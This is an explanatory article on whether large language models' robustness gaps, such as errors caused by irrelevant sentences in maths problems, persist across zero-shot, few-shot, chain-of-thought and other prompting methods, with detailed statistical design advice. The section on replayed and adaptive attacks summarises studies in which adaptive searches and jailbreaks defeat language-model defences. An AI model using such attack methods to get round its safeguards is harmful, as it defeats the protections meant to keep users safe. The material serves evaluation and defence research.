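# Do robustness gaps in large language models persist across prompting methods?

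## What a robustness gap is, and what a prompting method changes

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often answer a question correctly and then get it wrong after a change that shouldn't affect the answer. Suppose a model receives this school problem: "A librarian fills 6 shelves with 15 books each. Readers borrow 40 of the books. How many books remain on the shelves?" The model multiplies 6 by 15, subtracts 40 and correctly answers 50. Now someone adds a sentence just before the final question: "The librarian's daughter owns 12 books." The daughter's books have nothing to do with the shelves, but the model adds them and answers 62.

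Researchers say that such a model lacks robustness. Kumar and Mishra (2025) note in their survey, *Robustness in Large Language Models*, that the term has no standard definition, and their own definition includes safety and fairness as well as accuracy. It is easier to test the narrower question of whether a failure comes from the model or from the way the question was asked. The text that a user sends to a model is a prompt, and there are several established ways of writing one. If the library answer is wrong under all of them, the cause may be the model itself, but if it is wrong under one and right under another, the cause may be the first prompt.

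One wrong answer proves little, so researchers work with large sets of questions. Say that a model solves 80 of 100 original problems and only 60 of the 100 altered versions. The robustness gap is the difference between those two accuracies, and there are two common ways to state its size:

- Absolute drop: 80% − 60% = 20 percentage points.
- Relative drop: 20 ÷ 80 = 25%.

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the relative drop, which it calls the performance drop rate, because its models and tasks started from very different accuracies. The rate is negative when a model does better on the altered input, as sometimes happens. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) instead reports the share of the original accuracy that remains, or "normalized accuracy", so a fall from 80% to 60% gives 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75. The choice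 of scale can reverse a comparison between two prompts, so it is worth checking which one a paper uses.

Papers also differ in how they score models when each question has many altered versions. Shi and colleagues report both the average over all versions and a much stricter figure, the share of original problems that the model solves in every altered version. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts its alterations into groups and reports the drop to the worst one in each group. A worst-case figure will nearly always look worse than an average of the same answers.

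### Kinds of alteration

A perturbation is a change to an input that should not stop a competent solver from answering correctly. Romanou and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires that the correct answer stay the same and that the question keep all the information needed to reach it. The sentence about the daughter passes this test, but "A reader returns 12 books" would fail because it would change the correct answer to 62.

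An input can contain an instruction, some solved examples (demonstrations) and a question. Perturbations can occur in any of these. A change to the instruction can affect a whole set of questions, because they usually share one instruction, while a typo in a question affects only that question.

Character noise, such as a typo that turns "shelves" into "shevles", is the simplest family. Romanou and colleagues also split and merge words, insert stray spaces, and add quotation marks or blank lines at the start and end of the prompt. Most character noise imitates careless typing and appears in the question, though Zhu and colleagues put theirs in the instruction.

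Rewording changes how a prompt is phrased but keeps its meaning. Romanou and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each question in three ways: by swapping words, by rearranging the sentence, and freely. Zhu and colleagues instead reworded the instruction. They wrote it in six other languages and then translated it into English to imitate how people from different countries phrase things.

Distracting sentences add material that the solver should ignore. Shi and colleagues insert one such sentence into the question, using a template to control whether it is on the problem's topic, whether it names someone connected with a character in the problem, and whether its number is similar in size to the others. The sentence about the librarian's daughter meets all three conditions. Zhu and colleagues add distractors to the instruction instead, appending strings of random letters and digits or empty phrases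 such as "and true is true".

Changing the numbers alters only the question. With 7 shelves instead of 6, the correct answer becomes 65. This is not a perturbation in the stricter sense, which requires the correct answer to stay the same. It still counts in the wider sense, because anyone who can really solve one version can solve the other.

The last family consists of attacks found by search. An adversarial input is one that somebody has altered in order to make the model fail. Some attackers follow a fixed recipe. Others run a program that tries many small edits, sends each to the model and keeps the ones that do the most damage. Zhu and colleagues aim their search at the instruction and write the goal as

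$$\max_{\delta \in C} \sum_{(x,y) \in D} L\big(f([P+\delta,\, x]),\, y\big)$$

Here *P* is the instruction, *δ* the edit to it, and *C* the set of allowed edits. The model *f* receives the edited instruction together with a question *x*, and *L* measures how far its response is from the correct answer *y*. The sum runs over the set of questions *D*, so the search looks for a single edit that makes as many answers wrong as possible. This takes a lot of compute, around a hundred passes through the questions for each edited instruction. The search also tailors the edit to one model and one prompt, unlike a typo generator.

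### Ways of asking

A prompting method is a general way of asking, separate from the exact wording. For example, "Give a number" and "Answer with a numeral" are two wordings of one method. Researchers use "prompt sensitivity" to describe changes in results caused by wording alone, although some, including Romanou and colleagues, also use it for changes caused by typos in the question.

The basic terms come from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction and a question, with no demonstrations. A few-shot prompt puts demonstrations before the question, typically 10 to 100 in that paper and often fewer in later work. Neither prompt changes the model's weights, the numbers fixed by its training.

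Chain-of-thought prompting came two years later, from Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They kept the few-shot format but wrote out the working in each demonstration, so that the model would write out its own working before its answer. The library problem looks like this under the three methods:

| Method | What precedes the library problem | What the model writes |
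|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | "Solve the problem." | "50" |
| Few-shot | The same instruction, then: "Tom has 3 boxes of 8 pencils and gives away 5 pencils. How many remain? The answer is 19." | "The answer is 50." |
| Chain-of-thought | The same instruction and pencil problem, now answered: "3 boxes of 8 pencils make 24. Tom gives away 5, and 24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19." | "6 shelves of 15 books make 90. Readers borrow 40, and 90 − 40 = 50. The answer is 50." |

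Zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out its reasoning without any demonstrations. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, added "Let's think step by step" after the question. They then prompted the model again with its own reasoning and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to get a final answer in a usable form.

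Least-to-most prompting has two stages (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2022). The model first breaks the problem into easier ones (how many books did the librarian shelve, and how many remain after the loans?). It then solves them in order, adding each answer to the prompt for the next.

In program-of-thought prompting, the model writes a short program and an interpreter runs it. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proposed this because language models make arithmetic errors, especially with large numbers. The interpreter does the calculation, but the model still has to read the problem. If the model writes a line that adds the daughter's 12 books, the interpreter will add them.

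Self-consistency is used on top of another prompting method. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sample many chains of thought for each question, 40 in their main experiments, and take the most common final answer. If 25 chains end in 50 and 15 end in 62, the answer is 50. The vote removes errors only when the correct answer is the most common one, and it requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or options.

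Changing the prompting method usually changes several things at once. Demonstrations show the model what kind of problem to expect and how to lay out the answer, which is why, as Kojima and colleagues note, few-shot prompts can do without a separate answer-extraction step. Chain-of-thought demonstrations also give the model worked reasoning to imitate and room to write out its own. So if a robustness gap narrows between a zero-shot and a chain-of-thought prompt, the cause may be the reasoning, the examples, or just the tidier format.

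### Models that reason unasked

These labels date from a time when a model gave a bare answer unless the prompt asked for more. They do not fit reasoning models well, because developers train those models to work at length before answering. Even a zero-shot prompt to a reasoning model produces a chain of thought, often one that the user never sees. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, the software developer Willison described the new models in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* as a specialized extension of the "think step by step" trick.

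OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning best practices*, calls requests to think step by step unnecessary and sometimes harmful for reasoning models, and it recommends trying a prompt without examples first. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, found that such requests gave reasoning models only marginal benefits, while responses took 20% to 80% longer. Many other recent models write out steps by default, so the difference between prompting them with and without such a request is also becoming less clear.

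If a reasoning model given the same altered questions shows the same gap under "zero-shot" and "chain-of-thought" prompts, the experimenter may have run nearly the same procedure twice, because the model can reason internally under both. Adjusting the amount of internal reasoning gives a sharper contrast, where the developer allows it. Romanou and colleagues, for instance, ran GPT-5 with its internal reasoning at the minimum setting.

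### Three explanations for a gap

A robustness gap could reflect a model's stable abilities, an artifact of prompt design, or errors in the test itself. Romanou and colleagues argue that current evaluation practice has no principled way to tell the first two apart.

One possible explanation is that the model lacks a stable ability. It solved the original problem with a shortcut, such as using every number in the text, and the shortcut failed when the twelve extra books were added. Kumar and Mishra list reliance on such superficial patterns among the main causes of poor robustness. If this explanation is right, the gap should persist under other prompting methods, at least those that still let the model use the shortcut.

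Another possibility is that the model has the ability but didn't use it under that prompt. The classic evidence comes from Kojima and colleagues, whose one added sentence raised a model's accuracy on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, from 10.4% to 40.7% without changing its weights. This result shows that a low score under one prompt is weak evidence of inability, but it doesn't show that a better prompt closes a robustness gap, because the questions were unaltered.

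The remaining explanation is that the test recorded a failure that did not happen. Suppose the model replies "50 of the original 90 books remain", and the scoring program takes the last number it finds. It records 90 and marks the answer wrong. Kojima and colleagues found a large effect of this general kind on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, where zero-shot accuracy was 12.7% or 54.3% depending only on the phrase they used to extract the answer. If altered questions lead to longer or odder replies, such errors will occur mostly on those questions and produce a gap by themselves. A faulty alteration, like the reader who returns 12 books, will also produce a gap, and answers to the faulty question will be marked wrong under every prompt. Scores on the original questions can also mislead if the model memorised those questions in training.

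These accounts can all be true of the same set of results in different proportions. Separating them matters because each calls for a different repair. If irrelevant sentences cause a model's errors, someone can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon, perhaps by adding a line that tells the model to ignore irrelevant information. Retraining takes much more work. Brown and colleagues write that fine-tuning, which means further training on one task, usually requires thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples, and they warn that a model can pick up new shortcuts from narrow training data. Retraining may still be the right choice where the ability is missing. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, improved their models' results by training on problems with strong distractors. Retraining to fix a scoring error wastes money. If the model has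 no stable ability, a team that keeps revising the prompt may end up with wording that passes its own test questions and fails on the next batch from real users.

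## How to test whether a gap depends on the prompt

Suppose a team finds 20 altered questions that a model gets wrong under a zero-shot prompt. They ask the same 20 questions with a chain-of-thought prompt, and the model solves 12. This doesn't show that the new prompt closed most of the gap, because the model might have solved some of those 12 on a second try with the old prompt. The team also doesn't know how accurate the model is on the original questions with the new prompt. If the new prompt raises accuracy on original and altered questions by the same amount, the robustness gap is as wide as before.

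### The crossed design

A better experiment crosses the questions with the prompts, so that the model answers every question, original and altered, under every prompting method:

1. Collect the original questions and write an altered version of each. Finish this before the model answers anything, so that nobody can pick alterations that suit one prompt.
2. Write the prompts. A few-shot prompt should show the same demonstrations before the original and the altered question.
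3. Put every question into every prompt. With 400 questions, one altered version of each, and four prompting methods, this makes 3,200 inputs.
4. Run them all with the same model, decoding settings and scoring.
5. Calculate the drop under each method and compare the drops.

Step 4 is harder than it looks because decoding settings that suit one prompting method may not suit another. These settings control how a program turns the model's probabilities into text. They include temperature, which sets how much chance enters the choice of each word, and the maximum reply length. A limit that suits bare answers will cut off a chain of thought before it reaches an answer, so all the methods need the same generous limit. Self-consistency makes little sense at temperature zero because its chains would be nearly identical. The fair comparison for it is a single chain at the same temperature.

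The machine that runs the model can also affect the results. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found that readings of one unchanged model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between server instances. Running all the prompts in one session, in mixed order, protects against this. The internal reasoning setting should also stay the same across prompts, unless the test is about reasoning. After one course of further training, Kaplan measured a shift in a model's behaviour of 30 points with reasoning off and about 1 point with it on.

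*PromptAudit* (Camarato, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2026) applies this control. It asked five models whether 6,074 pieces of code contained security flaws, and changed only the prompt, keeping the data, decoding and answer-reading program the same. Self-consistency often produced no verdict, so a team also needs one rule for counting non-answers. Errors in reading answers can also create gaps. Because *PromptAudit* has no altered questions, it can show that accuracy depends on the prompt, but not whether a robustness gap does.

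For that, the quantity of interest is the interaction, the amount by which the gap differs between two methods:

$$I = (O_A - P_A) - (O_B - P_B)$$

Here *O* is accuracy on the original questions, *P* is accuracy on the perturbed ones, and *A* and *B* are the two prompting methods. A positive *I* means the gap is narrower under B. If the gap persists under both methods, both drops should be clearly above zero and *I* should be close to zero. If the gap came from method A alone, *I* should be about as large as A's whole drop, because B would have almost no drop.

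### When the scales disagree

The choice of scale can reverse the comparison, as these made-up results show:

| | Method A | Method B | Smaller drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original accuracy | 90% | 60% | |
| Altered accuracy | 70% | 45% | |
| Absolute drop | 20 points | 15 points | B |
| Relative drop | 22% | 25% | A |
| Drop in log-odds | 1.35 | 0.61 | B |

The alterations reduced the model's correct answers by 20 per 100 questions under A and by 15 under B. The model lost a larger share of its correct answers under B, where it had fewer to begin with, so B looks more robust only when the drop is measured in absolute terms.

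The last row uses odds, the number of right answers divided by the number of wrong ones. The odds fall from 9 to 2.33 under A and from 1.5 to 0.82 under B. In natural logarithms, these falls are 1.35 and 0.61, so B again looks more robust, and by a wider margin. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model for right-or-wrong results, works on this log-odds scale, so a researcher who uses it to test for an interaction has chosen that scale, perhaps without meaning to.

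Absolute and relative drops can also disagree in real results. *MSCR* (2025) describes a program that replaces single words in mathematics problems until a model makes a mistake. On one set of problems, accuracy fell from 47.0% to 11.6% for gemma-2-9b-it and from 30.6% to 6.6% for Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Gemma's drop is larger in absolute terms (35.4 points against 24.0) but smaller in relative terms (75% against 78%). This example compares two models rather than two prompts, but the arithmetic is the same.

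Sometimes the choice of scale doesn't affect which drop is larger. If A falls from 90% to 70% and B falls from 80% to 75%, A starts higher and ends lower, so its drop is larger on any scale that keeps the accuracies in order. In other cases, the choice of scale should depend on how the model will be used. Someone who runs a homework service and has to deal with each wrong answer probably cares about the absolute drop. It is best to choose the main scale before the run and to publish all four accuracies, so that readers can calculate the drops on other scales.

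The accuracies also matter because a prompt that reduced the model to random guessing would have no gap at all. In the made-up results, A is much better than B on altered questions, with 70% against 45%, however their drops compare. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar point about defences against attacks on machine-learning systems. It asks researchers to report accuracy without an attack as well, since a defence that ruins ordinary performance may not be useful.

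### How much of the difference is chance

The absolute drops of 20 and 15 points differ by 5 points, which is the interaction. Some of that difference could be due to chance in which questions the team collected and in how the model happened to answer them.

To estimate the uncertainty, start with single questions and score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Suppose the model solves the original librarian problem under both methods, but the daughter's 12 books mislead it only under A. Its drop on this question is 1 under A and 0 under B, so the question contributes 1 − 0 = 1 to the interaction. Other questions contribute 0, or −1, or occasionally 2 or −2. The average of these values is the interaction. If their standard deviation is 0.7 over 400 questions, the standard error is

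$$SE = \frac{0.7}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is 5 ± 1.96 × 3.5, which is about −2 to 12 points. So B's gap might be slightly wider than A's, or the same, or less than half as wide.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing two models using the differences between their scores on each question, and the same formula applies to a difference between two drops. This helps because some questions are hard under every prompt, and subtracting cancels out that shared difficulty. If the team had instead used a separate set of 400 questions for each of the four accuracies in the table, the interval would have been about −4 to 14 points.

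The formula assumes that the questions are independent, which fails when one original has several altered versions. GSM-Plus, for example, alters each school problem in eight ways. Four hundred originals would give 3,200 altered questions, but a model that gets one version wrong will often get the others wrong too. Miller calculated that allowing for such groups made the standard errors of Anthropic's models 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which has the same mathematics problems in many languages. On the reading test DROP, where many questions share a passage, they were 3 times as large.

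One remedy is to resample whole groups. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tests models on altered French text, keeps each original together with its lightly and heavily altered versions. It treats questions that share a source, such as a reading passage, as one group. A program then draws groups at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference. It repeats this 10,000 times, and the spread of the results gives the interval for the difference.

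A crossed design also produces many comparisons. Four prompting methods make six pairs, so five kinds of perturbation and three models give 90 interactions. If none of them were real, testing each one at the usual 5% level would still flag four or five on average. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* uses the Holm correction, which sets a stricter standard for each result when there are more tests.

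### Repeated runs and several wordings

A model with some randomness in its decoding can solve a question on one run and fail it on the next. Romanou and colleagues ran each input once in *Brittlebench*, and they acknowledge that they therefore can't separate this randomness from the effect of their perturbations. Some of a model's apparent sensitivity to a typo may be variation that would occur even if the text were unchanged.

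Asking each question several times in every cell of the design and averaging the scores narrows the interval. Suppose the variance of 0.49 in the example (a standard deviation of 0.7) consists of 0.30 from randomness in the answers and 0.19 from real differences between questions. Five answers per cell would cut the random part to 0.06, which would lower the total variance to 0.25 and the standard deviation to 0.5. The interval would then run from about 0 to 10 points, with no new questions. Extra runs can't reduce the 0.19, so at some point adding questions becomes more effective than adding runs.

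*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models answer the same questions, randomness in their answers is typically the larger part of the noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a difference between two models had to reach about 11 points to be significant without matching questions or averaging over repeated answers. Matching lowered this threshold to 8 points, and adding averaging lowered it to between 2 and 4. One model's answers under two prompts may well agree even more closely than two models' answers do, but that needs measuring.

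Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to get rid of the randomness with less computation. A model that solves a true-or-false question 60% of the time may then solve it every time, and one that solves it 40% of the time may never solve it. This turns the randomness into larger differences between questions, which rerunning won't average out. It can also change the accuracy itself, and not necessarily by the same amount for every prompt.

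Repeated runs can also be used to check the whole procedure. A researcher can run method A twice, treat the second run as method B, and calculate the interaction. The true interaction is zero, so the result shows how large an interaction chance alone can produce. Kaplan made a simpler comparison of this kind for 40 model set-ups. Two samples from the same set-up typically differed by about 3 points on a test of 180 prompts, and the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026), a study of keyboard and voice-input errors, goes further and repeats each condition five times with a new sample of questions and newly generated errors.

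The result can also depend on wording, since any experiment on a prompting method has to use particular sentences. Camarato and colleagues used one template for each method, so they describe their results as "template-level evidence." Suppose a team tries three wordings of each method and finds drops of 12, 20 and 25 points under method A, and 10, 15 and 19 under method B. The average drop is about 4 points smaller under B. But a team that tried only one wording of each could have found anything from a 15-point advantage for B to a 7-point advantage for A.

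Adding questions would not help, because it would only measure the same two templates more precisely. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found a similar problem when models grade or label text. Standard errors that ignored choices such as the prompt's phrasing and the judging model were 53% to 70% too small. The usual 95% intervals also contained the true value less often with more data, because they narrowed around an estimate that depended partly on the chosen set-up. A claim about "chain-of-thought prompting" therefore needs several chain-of-thought prompts, and the analysis has to treat their wordings, like the questions, as a sample.

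### Showing that two gaps are the same

The interval of −2 to 12 points includes zero, so the interaction is not statistically significant. A team can get a non-significant result just by testing too few questions, so this result does not show that the gap is the same under both prompts.

*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) reports that the model Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged none of 20 valid cases under either of two prompts. The p-value for the difference is 1, but the 95% interval runs from −16 to 16 points. Fable 5.1 correctly rejected 15 of 20 flawed cases under the first prompt and 18 under the second. This 15-point improvement was not significant either (p = 0.38), though it would be important if real.

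Published papers sometimes treat a high p-value as evidence of no interaction. *PILAPS* (2026), a bilingual test of how models infer unstated meanings, reports that prompting method did not interact with the language of the test (p = 0.75) or with the model's origin (p = 0.36), and it leaves both interactions out of its main analysis. That simplification seems reasonable, since the main result also held with all three prompting methods included. But the p-values are weak evidence that prompting makes no difference, because they don't show how large an interaction could have gone undetected.

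An equivalence test checks whether the gap differs between prompts by less than a chosen margin. Before the run, researchers set the margin at the largest difference they would regard as unimportant, such as 5 points in either direction. After the run, they calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and conclude that the gaps are equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin, each at the 5% level.

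In the worked example, the 90% interval is about −1 to 11 points. It includes zero and extends well past the 5-point margin, so the team can't conclude that the gaps differ or that they match. The experiment could never have shown equivalence at this margin, because with a standard error of 3.5 points, even a measured interaction of zero would have a 90% interval of −5.8 to 5.8.

It is better to calculate how small an effect the test can detect before running it. Kaplan uses the rule that a test will detect an effect of 2.8 standard errors 80% of the time. For the 400 questions, that is 9.8 points, about half of A's gap. Detecting an interaction of 5 points with the same reliability would take about 1,540 questions, or fewer if each question is answered more than once.

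The margin should also suit the size of the gap. If A's drop is 20 points, a margin of 5 allows B to remove up to a quarter of it, which many people would accept as "about the same". If A's drop is 6 points, the same margin would allow B to remove nearly all of it. The team must choose the margin in advance, because anyone can find one wide enough after seeing the interval. Kaplan's earlier *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) set its margin in advance, at 0.3 points on a seven-point rating scale. In the later work on behaviour, Kaplan acknowledges that neither of the two reference margins was fixed before the measurements.

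### Checking the altered questions

Faulty alterations, such as the question about the reader who returns 12 books, can make a gap look persistent because they lower the model's score under every prompt. Someone therefore has to check the altered questions before the run. Romanou and colleagues had a language model judge 100 examples of each perturbation on each test. For the riskiest kinds, such as typos and deleted words, three expert annotators also labelled 35 examples each. The altered questions kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the judged cases. *MSCR* relies on a later check, in which a second model confirms that each wrong answer is wrong for the reworded problem. This should catch many edits that change the answer, if the second model solves the reworded problem correctly.

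Altering a problem can make it harder even when the answer or the method of solution stays the same. Numerical changes are the clearest case. If the librarian fills 67 shelves instead of 6, the method is the same but the multiplication is harder. A program-of-thought prompt, which runs the arithmetic in an interpreter, would probably show a much smaller drop than a prompt that asks for a bare answer. The gap would then depend on the prompt, but because of arithmetic, so the result would reveal little about whether the model can cope with unimportant changes. Teams can choose new numbers of similar size, or ask people to solve both versions and see whether they make more mistakes on the altered one.

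### Keeping only the questions the model solved

Researchers often discard questions if the model got the original version wrong, because a question the model can't solve can't show a drop. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an attack counts only if the model handled the original input correctly. Discarding these questions inflates the measured drop whenever answers vary from run to run.

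Here is a made-up case with 100 questions, in which the alterations have no effect at all:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions the model always solves | 80 | 20 |
| Questions it solves half the time | 20 | 80 |
| Questions solved on the first run, and so kept | 90 | 60 |
| Altered versions of these that it solves | 85 | 40 |
| Apparent accuracy, original to altered | 100% to 94% | 100% to 67% |

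Under B, the team keeps 20 questions that the model always solves and 40 that it solved by luck. On the altered versions, the model again has an even chance on each of those 40 and gets about 20 right. The team records a drop of 33 points under B and 6 under A, which makes B, the less stable method, look less robust. It therefore also records a large interaction, although the true drops and the true interaction are all zero.

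Keeping all the questions avoids the problem. If a filter is necessary, the team can use one run to choose the questions and a new run to measure accuracy on both versions. In the example, accuracy on the kept originals would then also fall to 94% and 67%, and the false drops would disappear. The team should also keep the same questions for every method, since otherwise the methods would be tested on different questions.

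Something similar happened to Kaplan on a small scale. Kaplan chose to study one kind of behaviour partly because it had shifted by about 18 points in a preliminary run. With new questions, it shifted by 12 points. The preliminary estimate was imprecise enough to be consistent with the smaller shift, and effects chosen for being large tend to shrink when measured again.

### Replayed attacks and fresh ones

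Selection is strongest when a program searches for alterations and keeps the ones that produce wrong answers. The program in *MSCR* tries one replacement word after another and stops at the first wrong answer, with the model at a temperature of 0.6. If a model answers every version of a question correctly 98% of the time and the program tries 30 replacements, the chance of at least one wrong answer is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or 45%, even though no replacement lowers the model's accuracy. Retesting the model on each alteration that produced a wrong answer would show how many of the failures are repeatable.

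Suppose a team has searched for harmful alterations to questions under a zero-shot prompt and wants to know whether chain-of-thought prompting is more robust. They can replay the attack by giving the model the same altered questions under the new prompt, or they can run a fresh search under the new prompt. Replaying takes much less compute, but it can make the new prompt look better than it is, because the edits were selected to exploit the weaknesses of the zero-shot prompt. Some of the edits also succeeded only by chance and are unlikely to succeed again.

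To see how misleading this can be, take two prompts that both have 90% accuracy on the original questions. These numbers are made up:

| Where the search ran | Accuracy under A | Accuracy under B |
|---|---|---|
| Under A | 50% | 70% |
| Under B | 71% | 51% |

The fair comparison is between 50% and 51%, the results when each prompt faces the attack designed for it, and they are practically the same. A team with only the first row would report that B removes half of the 40-point drop, and a team with only the second row would report nearly the same of A.

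Carlini and colleagues set out this principle for defences in general, drawing mainly on image recognition. They call success against attacks not adapted to the defence "necessary but not sufficient", and they want researchers to adapt the attack to each defence. The following year, *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined thirteen published defences, with an attack adapted to each.

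Work on language models has reached similar conclusions, mostly in security, where the failure is a harmful action or reply instead of a wrong answer. Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found that none of 12 defences held up against strong attacks that adapted to them. *SecOPD* (2026) reports that one trained defence did fairly well against fixed attacks but failed almost completely against a search for attacks aimed at it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) tested several defences, including a prompt that gave the model a reminder. The defences appeared to give about three times as much protection against a fixed set of attacks as against an attacker who could try again.

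Less evidence bears directly on wrong answers. *MSCR* altered math questions to mislead gemma-3-27b-it, then gave the same altered questions to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o. Gemma's accuracy fell by 20 points on the school problems in GSM8K and by 17 on a harder set. o3's accuracy fell by 16 and 7 points, and GPT-4o's by 17 and 8. Smaller drops are expected when an attack is reused on models it wasn't designed for, but they could also mean that o3 and GPT-4o are more robust. Telling these explanations apart would require a new search for misleading alterations against each model.

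Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, searched for attacks under several prompting methods, including a direct question, chain-of-thought and self-consistency. However, they were trying to lower the model's stated confidence, and wrong answers were a side effect. Their design is right for this question, but the search would need to target accuracy.

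A fresh search should also give each prompt the same allowed edits and the same number of attempts. Self-consistency complicates this, because one attempt against a vote of 40 chains takes 40 times as many replies as an attempt against a single chain. It also helps to test each prompt on the questions altered under the other, as in the table. Carlini and colleagues advise checking that an adapted attack does more damage than a borrowed one. If questions altered under A lower B's accuracy more than questions altered under B itself, the search under B was probably too weak, and B's apparent robustness is unreliable.

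A test can use the same altered questions for every prompt if no search for failures produced them, as with random typos or the distracting sentences in Shi and colleagues' GSM-IC dataset. Replaying an attack can also show whether a new prompt fixes a known list of failures.

Anyone using a paper on attacks as evidence about prompting needs to check which step its "few-shot" examples are used in. In *SelfPrompt* (Pei, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the model under test rewrites sentences to mislead itself and then classifies them. The optional few-shot examples show it how to turn an ordinary sentence into a misleading one. Comparing results with and without these examples would therefore show whether they make the attacks more effective, but not whether a model is more robust when it sees demonstrations before answering.

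## The same altered questions under several prompting methods

Several teams have tested the same model on one set of altered questions under different prompting methods. Some gap between scores on the original and altered questions remained under nearly every method. The size of the gap varied, but in some cases this was because the scores on the original questions changed, not the scores on the altered ones.

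### Irrelevant sentences under four methods

The GSM-IC experiment of 2023 comes close to a fully crossed design. Shi and colleagues used templates to add irrelevant sentences to 100 GSM8K problems, producing 58,052 altered problems, and tested a random sample of 4,000. Their main model was OpenAI's code-davinci-002, a GPT-3 family model now only of historical interest.

The chain-of-thought, least-to-most and program-of-thought prompts all used the same worked example, a two-step problem about apples, while zero-shot chain-of-thought used no example. All four methods make the model write out its working in some form, so the results don't cover prompts that ask for only the answer.

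| Method | Original | Altered | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 95.0% | 72.4% | 22.6 points | 23.8% |
| Least-to-most | 94.0% | 77.5% | 16.5 points | 17.6% |
| Program-of-thought | 83.0% | 54.4% | 28.6 points | 34.5% |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 44.0% | 29.0% | 15.0 points | 34.1% |

Zero-shot chain-of-thought has the smallest absolute drop in accuracy, at 15 points, but nearly the largest relative drop. The absolute drop is small mainly because the model solved so few of the original questions with this method. Accuracy on the altered questions is also lowest with this method, so the small absolute drop is not a good reason to choose it.

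The comparison between least-to-most and chain-of-thought is easier to interpret because the two started with almost the same accuracy. Least-to-most lost about 6 points less. It also lost less with a second model, text-davinci-003, which fell from 80.0% to 68.4% under chain-of-thought and from 81.0% to 76.3% under least-to-most. All the altered questions come from the same 100 originals, so the uncertainty is probably several points in either direction, but the similar result across both models is some reassurance.

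The same kind of sentence also lowered accuracy the most across methods. With code-davinci-002, sentences on the problem's own topic left accuracy 18 points lower than off-topic ones under chain-of-thought, 13 points lower under least-to-most and 19 points lower under program-of-thought. This is what one would expect if the model generally has difficulty telling relevant facts from irrelevant ones. However, naming someone connected with a character in the problem ("Maria's neighbor"), rather than using an unrelated name, lowered accuracy by about 8 points under chain-of-thought and program-of-thought but only about 1 point under least-to-most.

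A model can get the same question wrong for different reasons under different prompting methods. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that last two months each, and the model has to work out what she spends in a year. The correct answer is $48. Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence about a neighbour who buys shampoo every 10 months. Under chain-of-thought, the model left out the fact that each bar lasts two months and answered $96. Under least-to-most, it used the 10 from the added sentence and answered $960. When prompted to write a program, it multiplied 12 months by 2 instead of dividing and got $192. A table of accuracies counts all three answers as the same failure, although only the least-to-most answer used the irrelevant number.

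Shi and colleagues also selected the 100 original problems in a way that can inflate drops, keeping only those that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. On an unselected set of GSM8K problems, chain-of-thought, least-to-most and program-of-thought each solved about 60%, but on the selected set they solved 95%, 94% and 83%. The first two therefore gained more from the selection and probably had their drops inflated more. Their drops are still smaller than program-of-thought's, so the selection is unlikely to explain why program-of-thought dropped more, though all the measured drops may be too large.

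### Taking a vote

Self-consistency narrowed the gap more than any change of method did. Shi and colleagues used 20 samples per question:

| Method, with a vote of 20 | Original | Altered | Absolute drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 96.0% | 88.1% | 7.9 points | 8.2% |
| Least-to-most | 99.0% | 93.4% | 5.6 points | 5.7% |
| Program-of-thought | 91.0% | 74.6% | 16.4 points | 18.0% |
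| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | 76.0% | 64.3% | 11.7 points | 15.4% |

For chain-of-thought, the vote removed about two-thirds of the absolute drop. This suggests that many of the failures were unstable, meaning that the model solved the altered question more often than not, but its single answer happened to be wrong.

Voting raised the accuracy of zero-shot chain-of-thought on altered questions by 35 points, the largest gain of the four and one that Shi and colleagues single out. But it also raised accuracy on the original questions by 32 points, so the absolute drop from original to altered questions narrowed by only 3.3 points. Most of the benefit was a general improvement that had little to do with irrelevant sentences.

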